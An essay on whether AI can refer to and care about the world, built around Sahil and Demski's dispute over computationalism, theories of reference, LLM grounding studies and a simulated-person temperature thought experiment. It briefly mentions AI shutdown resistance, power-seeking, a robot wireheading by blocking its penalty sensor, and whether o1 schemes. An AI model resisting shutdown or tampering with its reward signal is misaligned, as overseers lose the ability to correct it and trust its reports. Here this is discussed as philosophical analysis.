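# Does intelligence need reference and care? What it would take for an AI to care about the world it models

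## The claim and the background it needs

The researcher Sahil uses "referentiality" to mean a mind's connection to the things in its world, which includes both knowing about them and caring about them. He doubts that present AI systems have much of it. He stated the claim most directly in a footnote to *Questioning Computationalism*, a post by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. Sahil wrote that the division between software and hardware will block referentiality, and that without it an intelligence is much like a "wireheaded blissed-out" one, which repeatedly fails to share the "reality" that people have in common. (To wirehead is to obtain a reward signal directly, without the state of the world that the signal should indicate.) Demski replies that engineers can connect a machine's sensors to caring through a reward signal, as they already do in reinforcement learning.

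Sahil puts "reality" in quotation marks because he means the stable body of concerns that people share. People can learn strange things from quantum mechanics, even that the self is only one way of dividing up a wave function, and still care about roughly the same things as before. An AI could hold accurate beliefs about physics, medicine and law and still be outside human "reality" in this sense.

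Both men work on the risks of advanced AI, and their dispute bears on which risks come first. Demski explained Sahil's reasoning in September 2025 in *What, if not agency?*. If a caring connection is hard to build, it is hard to make an AI care about people and equally hard for an AI to care about itself. Sahil therefore expects competent self-protection and power-seeking to arrive later than other advanced abilities. Demski grants that Sahil has found a "technical flaw in some computationalist arguments" but does not share his doubts about the danger from autonomous AI.

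### The argument in steps

Sahil's footnote is compressed, and it helps to write the reasoning out with its missing parts:

1. Relevant intelligence needs referentiality.
2. Referentiality needs integration with a substrate, the physical stuff that a mind or program runs on.
3. Present software lacks that integration.

Present software therefore lacks relevant intelligence. Sahil uses "integration" to mean the mutual adjustment that lets a system care for its own parts and surroundings. The human body is the main example. The immune system attacks an infection too small for the person to notice. If the infection grows, the person seeks treatment, and family and doctors help.

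Sahil states premise 1 only as a condition. He says that if you think referentiality is necessary to relevant intelligence, then the software/hardware division will block that intelligence. A reader who rejects the condition can accept everything else he says about computers and still expect them to be highly intelligent.

Premise 2 has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, a mind must be integrated with its hardware to refer to that hardware and look after it. In the broad version, it needs this integration to properly refer to anything, including a friend or Jupiter. In Sahil's main thought experiment, aliens copy a person into a computer without the person's knowledge, and the person goes on regulating the wrong temperature. This supports the narrow version. A general conclusion about intelligence depends on the broad version, which needs further argument.

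Sahil himself treats premise 3 as a matter of degree. He says in a footnote that organisms have a lifelike, self-maintaining structure that machines lack, but he also allows there that GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run, "do have homeostasis", meaning that they hold some internal conditions steady. He wants to replace the yes-or-no question with one about how the parts of a system depend on one another.

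Then there is the word "relevant", which Sahil leaves undefined. It has at least three possible meanings:

- Capable performance, such as solving unfamiliar problems. Sahil is cautious here. In a footnote on creative problem-solving he calls the matter only "sort of relevant", and he treats a mind's reach (the range of things it can know and care about) as slightly different from its intelligence, though he thinks the two are probably closely related.
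- Sharing human concerns. The remark about failing to share "reality" fits this meaning best.
- Acting effectively on one's own behalf. Sahil predicts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will be too "stuck in simulation" to defend themselves very willfully.

The argument holds only if "relevant" means the same thing in the premises and the conclusion. If it means sharing human concerns, for example, premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because referentiality already includes caring. The conclusion then leaves open how capable an uncaring system might be.

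### Functionalism, coarse and fine

Sahil argues against a family of views in the philosophy of mind. Functionalism holds that a state counts as mental because of the job it does, not the material that does it. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, nurse the wound and avoid whatever caused it. Any state that does this job is pain, whether in a human, an octopus or a machine.

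Multiple realizability is the claim that the same mental state or computation can run on different substrates. For example, an abacus and a pocket calculator can both add 17 and 25 to get 42, one using beads and the other transistors. Programmers rely on this whenever they move a program to a new computer. Sahil complains that the same freedom "cuts the ties" between a computation and the particular thing that runs it.

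Coarse-grained functionalism, or computationalism, is the view that a mind's computation makes it the mind it is, regardless of what runs it. *What, if not agency?* gives the usual argument from this view that machines can think: my beliefs and desires depend only on the computation my brain runs; a computer can run that computation instead; therefore, a computer can have the same beliefs and desires. Sahil disputes the first premise. He says that to believe or want something, you must be able to refer to it, and a copy of the computation in new surroundings may refer to different things.

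Fine-grained functionalism still holds that function makes the mind, but it counts far more as function, including low-level biological activity. The two views differ on a thought experiment that Demski discusses, in which engineers replace a person's neurons one by one with tiny computers. A coarse-grained functionalist asks whether each device sends the right signals at the right times. A fine-grained functionalist also asks how the device gets its power, whether it matches the metabolism of a living neuron, whether it grows new connections as a neuron would, and whether it would respond to the same treatment if the person fell ill. This view doesn't rule out an artificial neuron, but it makes a satisfactory one much harder to build.

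Most recent writing in this area is about consciousness. Euan McLean, in *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, rejects two claims. The first is that a physically perfect, atom-level simulation of a brain would have the same conscious experience as the brain. The second is that a coarser simulation would be enough, running in real time on an ordinary computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface. *Biological computationalism (why computers won't be conscious)* (2025) summarizes a framework closer to the fine-grained view, in which neural computation is inseparable from the brain's physical and energy-limited dynamics, so there is no abstract algorithm to separate from the hardware.

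Sahil's argument overlaps with this work, but it is about what a mind can know and care about. A theory of consciousness would not settle that unless caring requires feeling, which is disputed. In his temperature example, the problem is what the simulated person's thoughts and efforts are now directed at. The simulation is perfect for all practical purposes, so missing detail is not his main complaint.

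### Reinforcement learning and its two channels

Demski's reply relies on reinforcement learning, a method of training a program by scoring what it does. The program, or agent, repeatedly receives an observation and a reward and then chooses an action. The observation may be anything, such as a camera image. The reward is a single number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the total reward it can expect:

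r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily later rewards count.

The agent therefore receives information through its observation channel and a score through its reward channel. Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes grinds its gears, and its makers fit a vibration sensor. If the sensor feeds only the observation channel, the robot may learn to predict exactly when its gears will grind but have no tendency to stop grinding them. Now suppose the makers also use the sensor to calculate reward, adding 1 for every parcel moved and subtracting 10 for every episode of grinding. A rough policy that moves 12 parcels an hour and grinds the gears once scores 2 an hour. A gentle policy that moves 6 parcels an hour and never grinds them scores 6, so training favours the gentle policy, and the sensor affects what the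 robot does as well as what it can predict.

Demski has this arrangement in mind when he objects to Sahil's statement that machine sensors can transfer causal information but not care. He says observations carry "care-agnostic info", while the reward input is a "care-shaping channel". He suggests that designers could use the reward input to punish gear-grinding, and could do that part of the training in simulation to avoid damaging real gears. Sahil answers that "it's unclear what kind of caring that is".

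The warehouse example also shows what "wireheaded" means. Suppose the robot finds that it can wedge a rag against the vibration sensor. It can then work roughly, move 12 parcels an hour and score 12, because it is never penalized, but the gears still wear out. Sahil compares an intelligence without referentiality to a wireheaded agent, whose signal stays good while the thing it stood for deteriorates.

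### Who says what in the dialogue

Much of the material for this dispute comes from *Questioning Computationalism*, whose mixed format makes it easy to credit a view to the wrong person. It opens with an essay in Demski's own voice, prompted by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's late change of mind about computationalism. A dialogue follows between two characters, FGF and CGF, named for fine-grained and coarse-grained functionalism. Demski wrote most of the dialogue in December 2023, with some lines by Sahil, and published it about two years later without updating it to fit his newer thinking. He added Sahil's comments on the draft as footnotes, along with his own replies to some of them.

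Demski warns that FGF "doesn't perfectly reflect Sahil", that CGF does not perfectly reflect Demski, and that Sahil has not signed off on the text. The footnotes bear the warning out. Sahil often objects to the character who is supposed to be on his side:

| Subject | FGF in the dialogue | Sahil in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | The line between them is easy to draw, unlike the line between biology and chemistry | This "rubs me the wrong way"; he believes less and less in separate "levels" |
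| Simulating the body's cells | As absurd as a thermostat that simulates its own sensor inputs | "Not very convincing or relevant" |
| ChatGPT's training | It covered everything | Data on the web is far from everything, and a fine-grained functionalist should be the first to notice |
| How ChatGPT handles new situations | Off the topic | "Quite the opposite": this is central |
| Computers in the world | A computer lacks the brain's rich embedding in the world | A computer is embedded too, but not in a way that is close to people and other animals |

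He is not comfortable with the label "fine-grained functionalist" either. He would rather call himself a "currency interdependentist", meaning that he thinks a mind depends more on how various "currencies" entangle than on how fine a level of detail one looks at. He also objects to FGF's contrast between the real and the simulated, since simulations are part of reality too. He thinks the difference lies in how far one thing's knowing and caring extends to another.

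So a good answer to FGF may not count against Sahil's position. When FGF says that a computer is not embedded in the world, CGF can point to its power cable and cameras, but Sahil has already conceded that point. Demski's side needs the same care, because he has second thoughts about some of his own arguments. In one footnote he claims that a mind's reach usually extends far beyond what it can apparently refer to, then says in an editor's note that he regrets the argument.

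### Difficulty, not impossibility

Sahil's considered view is weaker than the word "block" in his footnote, which suggests an impassable barrier. Elsewhere in the footnotes he says that it is hard to have a caring connection with something truly outside one's own being: "Not impossible, just requiring integration". He compares the task to making someone fall in love with you. Demski writes that the argument is "one of difficulty, not impossibility", and that Sahil expects even an uploaded person could become integrated with the computer that runs them.

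This sets Sahil apart from some other critics of computationalism. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner argues that AI can simulate consciousness but not instantiate it. On his account, symbolic computation is a description rather than an intrinsic physical process, and it needs an experiencing agent to sort continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. If Lerchner is right, more engineering of the same kind will not help. Sahil allows that it might help, and mostly disputes how much of it people think they need.

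Demski offers an analogy from video games. A faithful emulator of an old games console needs a considerably more powerful machine than the original, even though the console had very little processing power. Likewise, "just simulate it" can be sound advice in principle but take a lot of resources in practice, especially if the simulated part must also fit into a living body.

In this form of the claim, premises 2 and 3 concern what present systems lack and how hard it would be to supply. A single machine that looked after its own hardware would not refute Sahil, since he expects such machines are possible. *What, if not agency?* accepts that AI systems already show some resistance to shutdown, and reports Sahil's prediction that such behaviour will not become highly capable automatically as other abilities improve. Evidence that integration is easy to achieve would count against him. Demski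 suspects it is, and thinks an uploaded person's references could be set right "with only a little work".

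## How words and thoughts come to refer to things

Demski's guess that an uploaded person's references would need "only a little work" depends on what makes a word or thought refer to anything. Reference is the relation between the word "Paris", or a thought about Paris, and the city. It is narrower than Sahil's referentiality because it doesn't include caring. If a system can refer to Jupiter without any integration with its own hardware, the broad version of Sahil's second premise fails for reference in this ordinary sense, and he has to defend it as a claim about caring or about some richer connection.

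### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean something in themselves, apart from the meaning people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his illustration in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Suppose you know no language and have to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes you look up is defined only by other strings of shapes. You might learn which shapes go together, but it is hard to see how you would learn that one of them means "horse".

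Harnad's own solution was to tie symbols to the senses. A program might link "horse" to stored images of horses and to the features that distinguish a horse from a cow. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this links one internal representation to another and leaves open what makes the stored image an image of horses. They imagine a brain implant, the "sensorigraph", that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers train a network on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds of someone's experience. The network's word "football" would have rich connections to kicks, grass and crowd noise, but the network would have been trained only on recordings of other people's contact with the world.

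They conclude that the problem is about referential grounding, the tie between a representation and the thing it represents. They distinguish this from four other things researchers call grounding: ties to sensory representations, ties to other words, shared understanding between speakers, and links to a store of knowledge. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

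### Three accounts and the word "temperature"

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word's history can fix its reference even when the speaker knows almost nothing about the thing. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though Gödel is the one who fits Luke's information. This is because Luke's use of the name goes back, through other people's uses, to Peano.

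On this account, "temperature" works the same way. People built thermometers long before anyone connected temperature with the motion of molecules, and many of them believed that heat was a fluid. They still referred to the quantity that physicists study now, because their use of the word came from dealing with that quantity. Putnam made the point by imagining a Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Before chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but would have been talking about different liquids.

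The second account, teleosemantics, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan helped to develop, tries to explain how a representation can be wrong. Nerve endings in the skin fire in response to warmth, but they also fire in response to the active chemical in chilli peppers. If a state represented whatever caused it, these nerves would represent "warmth or chilli" and could never misrepresent anything. A simple causal account would also fail to explain how a brain can represent Santa Claus, the example in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*. Teleosemantics instead holds that what a state represents depends on function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that proponents usually take an item's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Evolution kept the nerve endings because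 they carried information about temperature, so on this account they represent temperature, and they misrepresent it when you eat a chilli.

Demski adopted a broad version of this view in *Teleosemantics!*. He says a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". The optimizing can come from evolution, learning, design or a speaker's choice of words. This explains why representation runs in one direction. A thermometer's reading and the temperature of a room carry the same amount of information about each other, but the reading represents the temperature and not the reverse. This is because the maker calibrated the thermometer to match room temperatures, while rooms aren't heated to make their thermometers accurate.

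The usual objection to teleosemantics is Swampman, a perfectly formed human who assembles by chance from matter in a swamp. He shivers and looks for a coat, but evolution never selected his nerves for anything, so a strict teleosemantic account implies that they don't represent the cold. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* replies that the aim of accuracy still explains his thoughts well, just as the desire to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. James Diacoumis, who commented on the earlier post, answers that nothing has optimized Swampman's thoughts. The reply works only if "optimized" can describe how a thing behaves now as well as how it came about. This matters for AI because a copied or simulated mind may behave like the original but have a very different history.

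On the third account, a word gets its meaning from its role in a structure. For example, "temperature" names the quantity that evens out when two bodies touch, makes mercury expand, and rises in a fever. The account works best for logical words. To mean "and" by a word, a speaker may only need to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer A and B separately from "A and B".

For other words, too many things can fit the same structure. If each floor of a five-storey building is warmer than the one below, the floors have the same order by temperature as by height, so the order alone doesn't determine which of the two a word stands for. Extra relations rule out some candidates, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an indefinite number of coherent networks would remain, and that something outside the network has to select the one that fits our world. Demski adds the case of a blindfolded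 person who believes she is in London when she is in Paris. Her detailed beliefs about her surroundings are about Paris and nearly all false, so matching them to the place they fit best would give the wrong answer. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) discuss the further worry that if every meaning depends on the rest of the network, a change anywhere could change meanings throughout it.

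### The octopus

A large language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector (a long list of numbers). In its basic training, it predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more likely. It therefore seems to be in the same position as someone trying to learn Chinese from Harnad's dictionary, with numbers in place of Chinese characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

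The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that such a system can't connect its words to things. In their 2020 thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands talk by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen a coconut, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but the octopus doesn't seem to mean anything by them.

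The argument depends on the premise that the octopus has access only to form (the signals and their patterns), while meaning is a relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail in practice, such as when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. But Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often answered such questions plausibly, and they rewrote the story so that the castaways never notice the switch.

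Without the prediction, the story supports only an intuition, and the premise about form is open to challenge. The castaways sent "coconut" because they were dealing with coconuts, so the patterns the octopus learned from weren't arbitrary. Mandelkern and Linzen base their case on this point.

### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen compare a model's output with a trail that ants happen to leave in the sand, in the shape of a sentence about Peano, and with a text message from Luke. The ants' trail refers to nobody, but Luke's message refers to Peano, even though Luke has no experience of Peano and no true belief that singles him out. So a model's lack of such experience and beliefs doesn't by itself show that its words don't refer. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

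They call the thesis that models' words refer "referentiality", a much thinner notion than Sahil's. They leave open whether the model itself refers, as a speaker does, and offer no proof that it belongs to the community. They do describe a person who seems to belong, Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, sentences about Peano. Most people would say that he refers to Peano, although he has never encountered any of the things that other people talk about.

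The philosopher David Chalmers goes further in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, arguing that a being with no senses at all, a "pure thinker", could still think. If so, a model's lack of senses doesn't show that it can't think. But the possibility of a pure thinker doesn't show that a language model is one. A pure thinker might be conscious, for instance, while a language model isn't. Masi (2026), in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*, argues that meaning for a subject plausibly needs conscious experience, and that a body, cameras and human feedback wouldn't supply it.

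The most direct challenge to borrowed reference is that it requires intention. Kripke himself said that you borrow a name's reference only if you intend to use the name as the person you heard it from did. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, your use of it for the aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't have the necessary intentions. They imagine Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees the cricket bat and assumes that she means it, yet most people would judge that she said something false. Her intention seems to settle which kind of bat her sentence is about.

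Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require some intention, but say it must be a minimal one, since small children refer successfully without any idea of what reference is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require only a minimal, implicit intention, which exists when an internal representation of the content explains what the speaker says. They deny that models have even this, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket.

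That is true only of the vector a modern model starts with. The model then computes new vectors that depend on the surrounding words, so it can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) cites research that has found features inside models corresponding to particular entities and shown that these features affect the output. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, this is the right sort of evidence for an implicit intention, though they would answer that the features record only how tokens go together.

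They have a better argument for that answer. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences and statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours, so nothing inside the model depends on what the words mean. A follower of Putnam can accept this, because people on Earth and Twin Earth could also be alike inside and still refer to different liquids. The argument does show that if a model's words refer, their history does much to determine which world they are about, and the model does little.

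### Function, training and evidence from inside the models

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states refer if they carry information about the world and learning or selection has given them the function of carrying it. This requires more than an inherited history of word use. A model can get the information from text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from other people's words, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A model trained on those words also gets information about uranium from them, at one further remove.

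It is harder to show that a language model has the function of describing the world, because next-token prediction is judged by the next token, which is a fact about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to a later stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions become the reward. They argue that this training gives the model the function of describing the world correctly, because the truth of an answer depends on how things are. When the model says something false, it fails by a standard outside language. They see nothing that would give CLIP such a function in its training, which teaches it to match pictures with captions. On their account, then, some text-only models have a better claim to refer to things than some models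 that process images.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rankings track truth. If raters wrongly believe that water boils at 100 °C even on a mountain, training will reward a model for giving that answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation may have the function of being accurate and still often be wrong, as when a prey animal flees from a harmless shadow. But training may instead have given the model the function of matching the raters' opinions. In Demski's terms, it is unclear whether the answers have been optimized to reflect the boiling point or the raters' beliefs about it. When those beliefs are correct, the same answers are rewarded in either case, so we can't tell from the rewards which of the two the answers were optimized to reflect.

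The difficulty shrinks when the score depends on the thing itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual 3D room. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects and received a name for each, such as "dax". The experimenters then shuffled the objects, told the agent to pick up the dax, and rewarded it if it did. The reward depended on which object the agent lifted, not on a rater's opinion.

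Other experiments have tested whether models that learn from text pick up some of the world's structure. Patel and Pavlick (2022) drew small grids with text characters, in which the position of one character stood for a direction such as "left" or "northeast". They gave models a few grids with the answers and tested them on others. GPT-3, the largest model they used, could handle new grids and even rotated ones, but the smaller models could not. They also gave the models colour words paired with screen colour codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 again did well, which suggests that its representations of colour words are arranged much as the colours are.

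Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared the internal representations of 12 models trained only on text with those of 14 models trained only on images. A linear mapping could convert one kind into the other, and the match improved as the models got larger. Researchers also found an internal representation of the state of the board in Othello-GPT, a model trained only on written lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board. All these models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are best read as a minimum for what training on text can produce.

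These findings show that text carries a good deal of the world's structure and that models pick it up. They don't settle what the models' states refer to, because the problem of the five-storey building applies here too. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and use the findings only to support an argument that also needs history and function. They also don't claim that a model with grounded states understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is worth if it doesn't bring understanding. Grounding has some bearing on the dispute between Sahil and Demski, because neither the causal account nor the teleosemantic one makes reference depend on integration with a substrate.

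### Unsteady referentiality and quasi-beliefs

Sahil complains that the words of present AI systems are unreliable guides to what the systems will do. In an online comment about whether to call OpenAI's model o1 deceptive, he wrote that it has "unsteady referentiality", at least from the human point of view. He said its use of words stays close to ours for a while and then becomes "totally bizarre beyond specific contexts". He thinks people should therefore be slower to trust a model that writes loving words, and slower to conclude that a model is plotting when it writes scheming ones.

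Chalmers proposes a more generous usage, in which a system has a "quasi-belief" that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. He would withhold the term in areas where models are inconsistent, but he thinks they have enough of a consistent core to justify many such attributions. Sahil replies that "behaviour" has the same problem as "belief", since we learned to interpret behaviour from people and animals. He also thinks the prefix hides the differences that matter. For example, rationalization resembles reasoning but works back from the conclusion to the reasons, and calling it "quasi-rationality" would make it sound like a milder form of rationality.

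One of Sahil's examples can test both views. A model whose training data stops at the start of 2022 might treat "yesterday" as 31 December 2021. Suppose a shop uses this model to handle refunds. The model passes every test the shop's owners think of. It places yesterday before today, names Monday as the day before Tuesday, and uses the past tense for yesterday's events. On 10 March, a customer writes that a faulty kettle arrived yesterday. The model enters the delivery date as 31 December, and the shop's accounting software, which has the right date, rejects the claim as ten weeks old.

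Chalmers's vocabulary lets us describe this quite well by saying that the model has a correct quasi-belief about what "yesterday" means and a false one about the date. We would say much the same of a patient who wakes from a long coma and gets the date wrong. Sahil can point out that the model passed its tests, so the owners had no warning of the failure. They could fix it by adding the date to the model's instructions, but he would count that as one of the patches that make a model's words look more like ours than they are.

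What happens after the correction helps decide between them. Once the patient learns the date, she revises many other beliefs, such as her age and which bills are overdue. If the model also uses the new date in its other tasks, it is reasonable to say it was simply mistaken. If it apologizes, gives the right date and goes on scheduling deliveries for January, its grasp of "yesterday" is as unsteady as Sahil says. Rhee argues that we judge other people's reference by this kind of evidence, including whether they can distinguish cases, accept corrections and return to the same topic. So "quasi-belief" fairly describes what a model does in the cases someone has checked, but Sahil is right that it gives us little basis for predicting what the model will do in others.

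### Referring without caring

None of the three accounts requires a system to care about what it refers to. Luke can refer to Peano without being interested in him. The nerve endings in your skin represent temperature, but they don't care whether you are comfortable. A network of relations can place "temperature" correctly among "fever", "ice" and "thermometer" without favouring one temperature over another.

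The stricter views add conditions, but they don't require caring about the thing either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a speaker to want to communicate something, and you can want to report the temperature of a lake without caring about the lake. Masi requires conscious experience, and people are conscious of many things they don't care about. Abbate and Gaudenzi, in *Grounding Intelligence*, propose a separate "Value Grounding Problem", adapted from Harnad's symbol grounding problem, and hold that artificial systems can be intelligent without motivations of their own. Sahil makes caring part of referentiality, but he needs an argument for this, since the ordinary theories of reference don't supply one.

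Teleosemantics comes closest to helping him, because it requires some process that favours accurate representations over inaccurate ones. Demski equates it with "reference maintenance", which means keeping symbols attached to the things they stand for. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* treats this work as a core part of intelligent behaviour and gives the example of a dial whose movement means current is flowing through a wire. If the wire comes loose, someone has to notice and reconnect it. For a dial or a thermometer, the owner usually does this. A machine that did it for itself would have to respond whenever its readings became inaccurate, and in that sense it would care about being accurate. But it could record a room's temperature perfectly without caring whether the people in the room froze.

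## The argument from a simulated person's sense of temperature

Sahil's main thought experiment, by contrast, is about a person who cares a great deal about being too hot or too cold, but whose efforts no longer protect what keeps them alive. Demski describes it in *Questioning Computationalism*.

You are lying in bed, adjusting the blankets, opening a window and turning the heater up or down to get comfortable. Without your knowledge, an alien superintelligence instantly scans you, your room and perhaps the whole Earth, down to the level of molecules, and begins to simulate it all. The simulation is perfect for all practical purposes, so the simulated person, "sim-you", also goes on adjusting the blankets. Like computers on Earth, the alien computer will stop if it overheats, and sim-you will stop with it. But sim-you knows nothing about the computer and can't feel its heat.

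Sim-you might turn up the simulated heater until the bedroom reaches a pleasant 20 °C, while the alien cooling system fails and the processor heats from 60 °C to 110 °C. Sim-you will feel comfortable until the simulation ends. Sahil says that someone in this position would give "absurd answers" if asked what temperature their brain should be. A sensible answer for a human brain is about 37 °C. By that standard, 60 °C would be fatal, but a processor can run at that temperature for years.

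*What, if not agency?* extends the point to pain and healing, which now concern simulated organs and do nothing for the computer. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Your thoughts about temperature are about the temperature of your body and your room, which you have to regulate to stay alive.
2. Sim-you's brain runs the same computation as yours.
3. Sim-you's thoughts about temperature are about simulated temperature.
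4. Sim-you's existence depends on the temperature of the alien computer, which is a different quantity.

If the first three steps are right, two minds can run the same computation and still think about different things. That would refute the computationalist premise that my beliefs and desires depend only on the computation my brain runs. The usual argument that a computer could have the same beliefs and desires relies on this premise, so it would fail too. The fourth step adds that sim-you's care for itself doesn't extend to something it needs to survive. Sahil concludes more broadly that multiple realizability makes computation both a powerful concept and a poor tool for analysing some of the most important questions about minds.

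The argument assumes that the aliens' simulation is perfect, which not everyone would grant. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) discusses his earlier suggestion that experiences such as hot showers may be hard to simulate. He agrees that the body plays a special role in them, but denies that it affects the brain in ways beyond standard sensory inputs and outputs. Sahil's aliens simulate the body and the bedroom as well as the brain, so the thought experiment doesn't depend on leaving the body out.

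### Which temperature is sim-you thinking about?

The claim that sim-you's thoughts are about simulated temperature needs support, because sim-you has the memories of someone who spent years in ordinary rooms. The claim relies on content externalism, the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on their physical or social surroundings. Putnam's Twin Earth is the standard argument for this view. He later applied the same reasoning to a brain in a vat, which is closer to Sahil's case.

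Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat of nutrients, where automatic machinery gives it the same stimulation an ordinary brain gets from the world. The machinery came into being by chance, so no programmer ever saw a tree and put trees into the program. The brain has had no causal contact with trees or with anyone who talks about them. Putnam concluded that its word "tree" can't refer to trees. He suggested that the word might refer to trees "in the image", to the electrical impulses that cause experiences of trees, or to the features of the program that produce those impulses. The same goes for the brain's words "brain" and "vat". When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it means at most that it is a brain in a vat in the image, which is false. Putnam therefore considered the idea that we have always been brains in vats self-refuting.

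Sim-you is more like someone whose brain was moved to a vat last night than like Putnam's brain, whose thoughts about temperature could hardly be about anything except simulated temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* says that the contents of the recently moved person's thoughts would stay the same, "at least for a while". When this person says "I have hands", the sentence means what it meant yesterday and is now false. By the same reasoning, when sim-you first thinks "it's cold in here", the thought is about ordinary cold and is false because sim-you isn't in an ordinary room.

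One might object that a new copy, unlike a moved brain, has no past of its own. The same is true of Swampman, but he formed by chance, whereas the aliens copied sim-you's memories from a person who had dealt with real rooms. Sim-you's word "temperature" therefore has a causal path back to ordinary temperature, much as Luke's use of "Peano" has one back to Peano.

Some of sim-you's words may change what they refer to sooner than others. What "this bed" refers to depends on what the speaker is dealing with at the time, so it may refer to the simulated bed immediately. "The bed I bought last spring" is more likely to refer to the bed on Earth. *What, if not agency?* asks whether an uploaded person's thoughts about their bed refer to the bed inside the computer or the one outside. Some may refer to one and some to the other.

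So the third step is probably wrong as a general claim about the first few minutes. This doesn't help the computationalist premise, because sim-you's thoughts keep their old content as a result of its history. A brain in exactly the same state, but with the history of Putnam's brain, would be thinking about something else. It also doesn't make sim-you any safer, because sim-you isn't worrying about the alien computer, whether the bedroom it's worrying about is on Earth or simulated.

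Sim-you's thoughts would probably change if it stayed in the simulation for years. In the late 1980s the philosophers Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian discussed cases of "slow switching", in which someone moves from Earth to Twin Earth without knowing it. At first the traveller's word "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth. After the traveller has spent years drinking the local liquid and talking about it with the neighbours, the word refers to that liquid instead. The traveller doesn't notice any change, and Boghossian used this to question how people can know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings.

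Slow switching would make the third step true. Over the years, sim-you would come to mean simulated temperature by "temperature", and most of its everyday beliefs about its room would be true again. But it would have spent those years dealing with simulated rooms, so it would still have no thoughts about the computer's temperature and would be no better at looking after the computer.

### Are simulated blankets real?

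Chalmers holds that simulated objects are real objects made of digital information, a view called virtual realism. A simulated blanket is a structure of data in a computer, and it does for a simulated person what a woollen blanket does for you. Simulated temperature is whatever plays the role of temperature in the simulated world. If Chalmers is right, a long-term resident of the simulation isn't under an illusion when it says it has a warm blanket.

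Virtual realism doesn't close the gap between sim-you and its substrate. The simulated temperature of the bedroom is a state of the alien computer, but it isn't the computer's own temperature. The computer can go on storing the number 20 for the bedroom while its processor reaches 110 °C, just as a hot laptop can run a weather model that predicts frost. Sim-you can change the stored number by turning up the simulated heater, but this doesn't cool the processor.

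A commenter on *Questioning Computationalism* defends sim-you in a similar way. In a perfect atom-by-atom simulation, simulated cells respond to simulated temperature exactly as your cells respond to ordinary temperature. Sim-you will feel cold and reach for the blankets, and it will die within the simulation if its simulated body gets too cold. The commenter concludes that sim-you keeps its survival drives and that the chip's temperature is irrelevant to them. Another reader agreed and said the original argument "sounds dead".

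The commenter is right that sim-you still has a working drive to survive, and the thought experiment doesn't show that sim-you has stopped caring about itself. But sim-you can die if it freezes in the simulated bedroom or if the alien computer overheats, and its drives protect it only from freezing. A commenter on *What, if not agency?* puts it more accurately, saying that sim-you now has two temperatures to care about.

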